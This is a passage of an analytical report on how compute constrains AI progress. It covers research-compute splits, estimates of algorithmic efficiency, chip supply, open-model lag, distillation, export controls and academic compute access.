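Suppose an established method leaves a removable loss of 4 × C^−0.05 and a new method leaves 4.4 × C^−0.07, where C is compute in units of the lab's smallest test. The new method is worse at one unit, with a loss of 4.4 against 4.0, and still worse at ten units, with 3.7 against 3.6, so the lab might well abandon it. But the two methods are equal at about 120 units, and at 10,000 units the new one is better, with 2.3 against 2.5. The established method would need almost six times as much compute to reach the same loss.

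A lab can reduce this risk by testing several sizes and extending the trend, but the extended trend can also be wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used scaling experiments to recommend that developers spend most additional compute on bigger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his models. At that size the two recommendations give similar results, and the mistake hurts performance only in larger runs.

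Methods can also interfere with one another. Gundlach and colleagues tested several improvements separately, and multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute. When they combined the improvements in one model, the saving was 7.9-fold. A lab therefore has to test improvements together as well as separately.

Many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. Anson Ho, who cites Paino in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), adds that some methods can't be tested at small scale at all. For example, training a model to reason step by step would probably have achieved nothing with GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, but it is very effective with models of GPT-4's size.

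### How labs divide their research compute

This need for repeated testing helps explain why final training runs use so little of research compute. The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI, covers OpenAI in 2024 and is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, for a full research cost of $2 billion, and added the training compute to get $5 billion for research and development.

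Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had paid for the final training runs of the models it released or announced up to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The run would have cost $130 million if all three values were at their lowest and $1.2 billion if all were at their highest. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of calculations and converted it to a cost. The total was roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion.

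Every step involves some guesswork, and the investor documents included a projection for the last months of the year, but the conclusion is fairly secure. The final runs' share would be 12% if OpenAI had spread its research cost over one year, and 8% if it had spread it over three. If the final runs had cost twice as much as estimated, their share would still be less than a fifth.

Whitfill and Wu appear to have taken their assumed ratio of research to training compute from the same figures. If Epoch AI is right, most of OpenAI's "training" category was not final training, and probably included large trial runs and models the company never released.

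Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, later made a similar estimate for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the prospectuses for their January 2026 listings in Hong Kong. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai had spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations, chip speed, hourly price and utilisation, the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a run achieves. Final runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

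MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), although that figure still includes the experiments behind them. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only fees paid to outside suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

A run's share of spending also differs from its share of calculations. Chips often stand idle between experiments or while researchers fix a fault, but a lab keeps them as busy as possible during a final run. If experiments use chips half as fully as final runs do, a final run that takes 10% of the money accounts for 18% of the calculations.

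Two open projects provide more direct evidence. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses records for the OLMo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Of 8.34 million chip-hours, 82.2% went to development and 17.8% to final runs. These figures exclude another 4.9 million hours that the institute used to generate training data on a different type of chip.

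Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, where the final runs are very large, and more than 91% for every later stage. In an earlier project that consisted mainly of pretraining, development took only about half. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra stages, since each has its own settings and data to test.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) examines a more experimental project, the speech model Moshi, using logs of 3,534 runs from the open-science laboratory Kyutai, which made it. Design and tuning took 71% of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, studies for the paper and safety checks 11%, and final training less than 4%. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the conventional language model inside Moshi and about 40 times for the new speech component.

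| Developer | Share of final training runs | Measured in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Spending | Press reports and estimates |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | Spending | Company filing and estimates |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | Spending | Company filing and estimates |
| Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 3 | 17.8% | Chip-hours | Internal records |
| Kyutai, Moshi | under 4% | Chip-hours | Internal logs |

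The Moshi result suggests that original work needs more experiments per final run. If so, companies that follow the leaders should need fewer, because they already know what works. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax fits it, but Z.ai devotes about the same share to final runs as OpenAI. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

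### Splitting progress into compute and algorithms

One way to estimate how much algorithms contribute to a gain in capability is to subtract the part explained by extra training compute and credit algorithms with the rest. This is a form of growth accounting, the method economists use to work out how much of a country's growth comes from better technology and how much from more workers and machines.

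Whitfill and colleagues use this version, in which growth means the yearly change in the logarithm:

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

The number γ (gamma, unrelated to the weight in the CES function) is the slope measured within the Llama and Qwen families. It shows how much the time horizon rises with compute when methods stay the same.

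If γ is 0.43, ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.7. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold a year. At this value of γ, a 3.3-fold rise requires 15.8 times as much effective compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If it grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency must have grown 3.5-fold (15.8 / 4.5). Compute then accounts for 54% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 46%.

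The estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency is very sensitive to the slope, γ. It would be 2.4-fold a year if γ were 0.5, and 6.6-fold if γ were 0.35. Any error in the other figures also affects the estimate.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Anson Ho and colleagues published the standard estimate of algorithmic progress in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected the loss, size and training data of hundreds of models, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of text becomes more productive every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by two-thirds each year, and efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

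Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the model wrongly assumes all labs have equally good algorithms in any given year. Some labs have better ones, and a lab's algorithms may affect how much data it uses. A lab with excellent algorithms might stop at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead, while a weaker rival uses far more to catch up. An analyst who can't see the difference in algorithms would conclude that data helps very little. Because data use grew over the years, the analyst would then attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which the model uses to represent better algorithms. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the analyst would instead overestimate the effect of data and underestimate algorithmic progress.

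Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent β in the scaling law is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues obtained about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means they overstated the growth rate of efficiency about ninefold, and efficiency would grow by about 13% a year instead of tripling. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. In his 2026 article, Ho describes the criticism of his paper as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

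Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold a year avoids part of this problem because the slope comes from models with the same algorithms, but it has the sensitivity described above. Ho lists the result as threefold, with an interval from twofold to fortyfold.

Ho's best guess for 2026 is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He based this judgement on several studies, and it covers all stages of training, whereas his 2024 paper covered only pretraining. Some of those studies choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and fit a trend line to them. With few models, this method can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, an xAI model with similar scores, and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of about 240 million-fold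 in a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) | Pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | Mostly pretraining, measured by time horizon |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Pretraining of large models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho (2026) | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | All training |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a higher rate, 16- to 60-fold a year, for models that reach a level others have already reached. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a lower rate, about 1.6-fold, when the data and model size stay the same.

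Catching up is easier than advancing because a new model can learn from the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and needed 3% of the training compute. The usual calculation shows a huge gain in efficiency because it includes only that 3% and omits the compute used to train the larger model. Estimates of catch-up progress are therefore a poor guide to how fast the leaders could advance with a fixed amount of compute.

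A tenfold yearly gain from algorithms alone is hard to believe. Ho observes that it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. He thinks better training data explains much of the difference. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That figure leaves out the later training stages, where developers have recently made large gains.

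### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues offer another explanation of how efficiency could rise so much when the designs changed so little. They took a small modern Transformer and replaced its newer parts one at a time with older versions, then measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, far below 22,000-fold.

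Researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, even though neither design had changed.

If the trend holds up to the size of leading models in 2023, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a gain of 352 times. The Chinchilla rule, whose benefit also grows with scale, multiplies that by 3.7, and all the other improvements together multiply it by about 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that measure the change to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the progress they can explain. In very small runs,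 the total gain would be only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in computer hardware over ten years.

Efficiency gains that grow with compute undermine growth accounting, which treats compute and algorithms as separate. Suppose a method makes training more efficient in proportion to C^0.25, where C is training compute, and a lab then uses ten times as much compute without changing its methods. Effective compute rises by a factor of 10^1.25, or 17.8. An analyst would attribute a factor of 10 to compute and the remaining factor of 1.78 to better algorithms, although the lab had not found any. Attributing the whole rise to compute would also be wrong, because the extra factor of 1.78 depends on the method.

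The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same improved type of Transformer. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers who use an old design as their baseline can mistake the growing benefit of one invention for a steady supply of new ones.

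The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiments used at most about 10^18 calculations, but the estimate for 2023 is for runs of 10^22, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate. Few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, and better training methods might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023 and includes no experiments on data. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

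The basic finding is still persuasive because the gap between the two designs widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The finding also means that developers with small training runs have gained less from the same published ideas.

### What limits the supply of compute

For the field as a whole, chips were the most visible limit in late 2026. Epoch AI reported in October that new computing capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold a year for the total stock of chips. A small stock can grow faster than the sales that add to it, but if sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate.

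The supply of computing power rises when factories make more chips and when each chip becomes faster. Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% in one quarter to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing power doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

Spending on compute was growing faster than the supply of chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending was increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for 2026. In November, Epoch AI reported that demand for chips still exceeded supply.

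This makes it unlikely that a lack of money was limiting the total supply of compute at that time. What limited the supply of chips is less clear. An AI chip needs fast memory, so a memory shortage would appear in the sales figures as a shortage of finished chips. An electricity shortage might not appear in them at all, because a chip counts as sold even if its buyer lacks the electricity to run it.

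A single lab can get around the shortage by renting from a rival. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI may rapidly increase their share of the world's compute for a few years. For example, if a lab buys 10% of new chips and increases its purchases fourfold a year while total sales grow 2.5-fold, it would be buying all new chips in about five years.

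Money would probably run out first. If Anthropic's annual rate of $40 billion kept quadrupling each year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion after three years, comparable to Italy's annual output. You concludes that once the leading labs have taken most of the available compute, further growth at this pace would require transforming the economy.

### The slowdown that CSET predicted in 2022

Earlier predictions of a limit are a reason for caution. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the growth of training compute could not last and might already be slowing, because large runs were too expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and data traffic between so many processors was hard to manage. CSET was almost certain that developers could not overcome these problems well enough to maintain the previous decade's growth.

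They came close to doing so, at least until 2024. One of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012, an increase of 5.3-fold a year. The estimate of four- to fivefold annual growth since 2010 includes two years after the forecast. Companies paid much more than CSET expected, and Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 imply that OpenAI could use at least 40,000 chips together on one model.

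The forecast may prove more accurate for the years since then. Developers have published little about the compute behind recent models, but Ho's remark about the year before his article suggests that the largest training runs were growing more slowly. Even so, research compute as a whole may not have slowed, since most of it goes to experiments.

CSET also concluded that if progress was going to depend more on algorithms, governments should put more effort into training and attracting researchers, and not just try to outspend rivals on compute. The forecast was wrong, which weakens this argument but doesn't show that compute was the better investment.

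### If compute grows more slowly

Slower growth in compute would slow progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Whitfill and colleagues combine the two effects in a simple model. They assume that research effort consists only of experiment compute, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes proportional to that of experiment compute. In this model, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon also halve.

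A simplified case shows how much the second effect matters. Suppose training and experiment compute both triple every year, and algorithmic efficiency also triples, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If the growth rate of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, compute grows 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 5.2-fold a year if algorithms keep improving threefold, but only threefold if their growth rate halves too.

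Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. If the old trend continued, AI systems would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more demanding goals because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown begins.

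The authors call the scenario primarily illustrative. It assumes at the start that the time horizon doubles every seven months, which is probably too slow for 2026, since METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Faster progress would bring all the dates forward, so more of the gains would come before growth in compute slows.

The largest assumption is that research labour does not matter. If labour contributes 40% of research effort and continues to triple every year, algorithmic efficiency in the simplified case would grow 2.2-fold instead of 1.7-fold, and effective compute would grow 3.7-fold instead of threefold. That is still far below ninefold, because more researchers cannot make up for smaller training runs. The extra labour would help even less if labour and compute are complements.

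A slowdown would be worse if the best methods help more in larger runs, because smaller runs would then gain less from ideas researchers already have. Gundlach and colleagues add that labs might also fail to recognise new ideas whose advantage appears only at a scale too large for them to test. Better training data may be the main exception, since it could continue to improve models without larger runs, although no one has measured how far its benefits depend on scale.

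## What happens to researchers with less compute

Many AI developers, and almost all universities, have far less compute than the leading American companies. Their results are evidence of how tightly compute limits research. If groups with a tenth of the chips nearly keep up, other inputs can make up for much of the shortage, but if they fall far behind, compute is hard to replace. These groups also differ from the leaders in money, staff and aims, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of compute.

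### What a clean comparison would need

The best evidence would come from a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one input for some groups and not for others. Economists then compare how much each side's output changed:

effect = change in output of affected groups − change in output of unaffected groups

Suppose a new rule cuts the chip supply to labs in one country. Their best models gain 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index over the next year, while labs elsewhere gain 14. The rule's estimated effect is a loss of 4 points.

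This estimate is right only if both groups of labs would have improved equally without the rule. Researchers also need to know how much compute the affected labs lost, and funding and staff must not change in only one group. Finally, the two groups must not influence each other. Labs that lose chips may slow down very little if they copy methods from labs that kept theirs, even though the whole field would have slowed if every lab had lost chips.

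### The compute gap and the capability lag

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. Some Chinese companies are much richer. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, though OpenAI committed almost that much to compute for 2026 alone.

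Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on the index they used (90% interval: 7 to 11).

These two figures don't quite agree, since at 14 points a year a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. This is because Edwards and Emberson used a lenient test for the lag. They re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

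Open models may be more than six months behind the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although a poor hosting service can also make an open model look worse than it is.

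The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against computer networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

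AISI limits its conclusion to cyber skills and cautions that open models may not repeat the large jump that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. It is therefore too early to say that the lag is shrinking.

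Estimates for individual models show how loosely compute and capability can be related:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (calculations) | Index, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

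Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with about an eleventh of the training compute. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but unless they are wrong by a large factor, Kimi K2.5 still used less compute than either.

### Why a tenfold gap can cost only months

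The length of a lag depends on how fast the leaders are moving as well as on how far ahead they are, so a lag of a few months does not necessarily mean that compute hardly matters.

In the earlier example based on Whitfill and colleagues' slope, ten times the training compute multiplied the time horizon by 2.7. If the leaders' time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, a gain of that size takes them ten months. A lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would therefore be ten months behind. If the time horizon doubles every three and a half months, the same compute gap would put the lab only five months behind.

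The observed lag of about six months is therefore compatible with a large effect of compute at either pace of progress. At the older, slower pace, the lag corresponds to a fourfold gap in effective compute, so labs with a tenth of the compute would have made up the remaining factor of 2.5 in other ways. At the faster pace, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic, the compute gap alone would explain the whole lag.

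The tenfold gap may also overstate the difference in research compute. A company's total spending on compute includes the chips that serve its customers, and the American companies have far more customers.

Ho thinks the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has stayed fairly steady. He expects the American companies' new data centres to widen the compute gap in the near term. If the capability gap then grows too, that would be better evidence of compute's effect than a comparison at a single date, because many of the permanent differences between the companies would cancel out.

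### Three ways of catching up

A compute-poor lab can find better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Ho assesses how much each could help by asking whether it helps compute-poor labs more than compute-rich ones, since a technique that makes every lab twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

**Finding better methods.** A shortage of chips encourages labs to look for ways to use less compute. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs to generate text, and a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A small lab also loses less money when a risky training run fails. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more in larger runs. Ho adds that the richest labs probably have the best researchers, partly because they pay more.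 He notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and concludes that the search for better methods may favour rich labs.

The record of past inventions is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho concedes that an idea from a rich lab may not have needed much compute. OpenAI and Google also employed many of the field's researchers, so they would have produced many of its ideas even without more compute than others.

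Labs with less compute can copy methods from richer ones, because researchers change employers, exchange gossip and reconstruct methods from published results. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's model, R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Even a lab that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and by then the leaders would have advanced further. Rich labs can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the cost of research.

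Ho considers distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, the most promising route for researchers with less compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It alleged that MiniMax used at least 10 million exchanges, which would come to 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) at 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to pass on R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

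Those smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, show the technique's value and its limits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. Size is the number of active parameters, meaning those a model uses to produce each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
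| Qwen trained on R1's output | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Same | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Same | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Same | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores 22 points lower on GPQA. Ho finds that the technique also saves more compute on MATH, where it reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more, compared with several-fold on GPQA.

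For general ability, Ho relies on less direct evidence. The open model OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as much training text, but other improvements contributed to that result. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet users in blind comparisons preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho infers from this evidence, with little confidence, that training on a stronger model's output can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

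He doubts that this is enough to close a tenfold gap. A small model can't learn everything a large one can do, and models trained this way may do well on popular benchmarks but poorly elsewhere. The Decoder suggests that this kind of training may explain Kimi K3's weak results on software flaws. Leading companies can also keep their best models private. To reason well on a wide range of tasks, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, which the lab has to pay for.

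When a lab trains a model on the output of a rival's stronger model, the compute gap between them looks larger than it is, because the figure usually reported for the new model leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one. The usual figure for DistilBERT, for example, leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A lab that catches up this way has not shown that it could have reached the same level alone.

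### American export controls

In October 2022, the United States limited exports to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds, and of the equipment to make them. A comparison of companies can't provide a natural experiment on the effects of having less compute, and these limits may not provide a clean one either, because Nvidia then sold chips designed to stay below the thresholds. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

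*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records that the US government tightened its chip export rules in October 2023 and December 2024. In January 2025 it announced a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration cancelled it that May and partly relaxed the controls in December. According to the newsletter AI Central, Congress responded in March 2026 with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to check where their chips are. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes growing interest in Congress in also restricting Chinese access to chips rented through cloud services.

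The relaxation allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, a newsletter article, reports that ten approved Chinese companies may each buy up to 75,000, or 750,000 in total. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026, four times the reported quota, would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply in a year until at least 2028.

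Repeated changes like these make it hard to compare the periods before and after. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, finds that performance on AI benchmarks rose after each round of restrictions. But scores were rising almost everywhere in those years, so the increase does not show how fast they would have risen without the restrictions.

It is also unclear how much compute Chinese labs lost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to check who ends up using a chip, detect shipments through third countries, or prevent restricted companies from renting chips abroad. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found signs in Tencent's published code that the Chinese company had used restricted A100 chips, and reported that Chinese labs had also trained strong models on permitted ones. Stockpiles bought in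 advance further delay the controls' effect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites reports that China had stockpiled chip-making equipment and materials in anticipation of the controls.

Documented chip smuggling is small compared with the number of chips the largest developers use. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held about 450 chips, while OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on at least 40,000. Total smuggling is presumably larger, but no one knows by how much.

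These leaks weaken the argument that Chinese labs succeeded without advanced chips, because the labs had more compute than you would expect from the export rules. Company spending is a better guide to how much they had than the rules are, since it should include chips rented anywhere. By that measure, MiniMax and Z.ai were still far behind in compute.

Other inputs changed at the same time. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that tensions between the United States and China made ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. If some of them joined Chinese labs instead, the extra talent may have hidden part of the damage from the export controls.

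Statements by the people who run the labs seldom help to separate these causes. Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's leaders, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. His statement contradicts the impression that Chinese labs have overcome their shortage of compute, but it doesn't identify chips as the cause. Brookings attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to a lack of capital as well as to export controls.

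The H200 sales could show whether export controls were the main limit. If they were, approved companies should buy their full quotas and gain on the American labs. If the companies leave much of their quotas unused, the main limit is more likely to be a lack of money or suitable data centres, unless Beijing discourages the purchases. The test would be imperfect because the approved companies are probably among China's strongest.

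### Universities moved to other topics

Universities have far less compute than Z.ai or MiniMax. A 2024 survey, cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time. The evidence mostly suggests that this shortage leads academics to work on different questions rather than to produce less.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable models and looked at the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs made around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one came from universities alone.

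Besiroglu and colleagues found that academics turned to models that companies had already trained. The number of papers on Google's BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Across the 25 largest areas of machine learning, a 10% increase in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%. Because these figures are shares, they don't show that universities did less research.

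Academic work on large models has since grown rapidly. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight conferences' papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar systems. The share of accepted papers on these models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Academics led 4,851 papers in the full sample, and industry researchers led 1,425. The median accepted paper used four chips, and typical use stayed about the same over the three years.

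Academics could do this because most of the work doesn't require training a model from scratch. Only 13% of the papers studied pretraining, the stage where projects used significantly more chips, while 49% studied how finished models run and 36% studied later training or adaptation. Many of the chip counts are unreliable. Only about a sixth of the papers stated how many chips they used, and when Hao and colleagues checked 140 of those papers with their first authors, 46% reported using more chips than the paper stated.

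Hao and colleagues also found that papers using more computing power tended to receive more citations. But well-equipped groups tend to have better-known researchers and wider networks, so this doesn't show that computing power itself leads to more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which examined papers at leading language-processing conferences, is more sceptical.

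*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) used the unexpected success of deep learning in 2012 to study the effect of unequal access to compute, because that success suddenly made compute more valuable to AI researchers. In 171,394 papers from 57 conferences, large companies and universities in the world's top 50 became more prominent at the major AI conferences after 2012, while other universities fell behind the companies. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this to unequal access to compute. But the success of deep learning also raised the value of large datasets and of people trained in the new methods, and companies and elite universities had more of both.

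Besiroglu and colleagues list other reasons why academics have moved away from large models: universities lack engineers who can run large clusters, and many academics prefer questions that need little compute. More chips alone would not bring these researchers back to large models. Their move to other topics slows progress only if the work they gave up was more valuable than the work they do now, and we can't determine that by counting papers.

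### When academics gain computing time

The cleanest evidence on compute and academic output comes from *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024), which studied XSEDE, a programme that gave American researchers free time on a network of supercomputers. A committee judged how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so administrators then reduced the recommended amounts by a formula. Two projects with the same needs could therefore receive different amounts only because one applied in a busier period.

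Boudou and McKeon compared 711 projects, accounting for the recommended amount, the field, the starting year and the share of funding from the National Science Foundation, which affected the formula. Projects that received ten percentage points more of their recommended computing time produced about 15% more papers. Researchers with more time also chose newer and less popular topics, including some they had not worked on before. Their papers appeared in equally good journals but received fewer citations, possibly because fewer people work on unusual topics.

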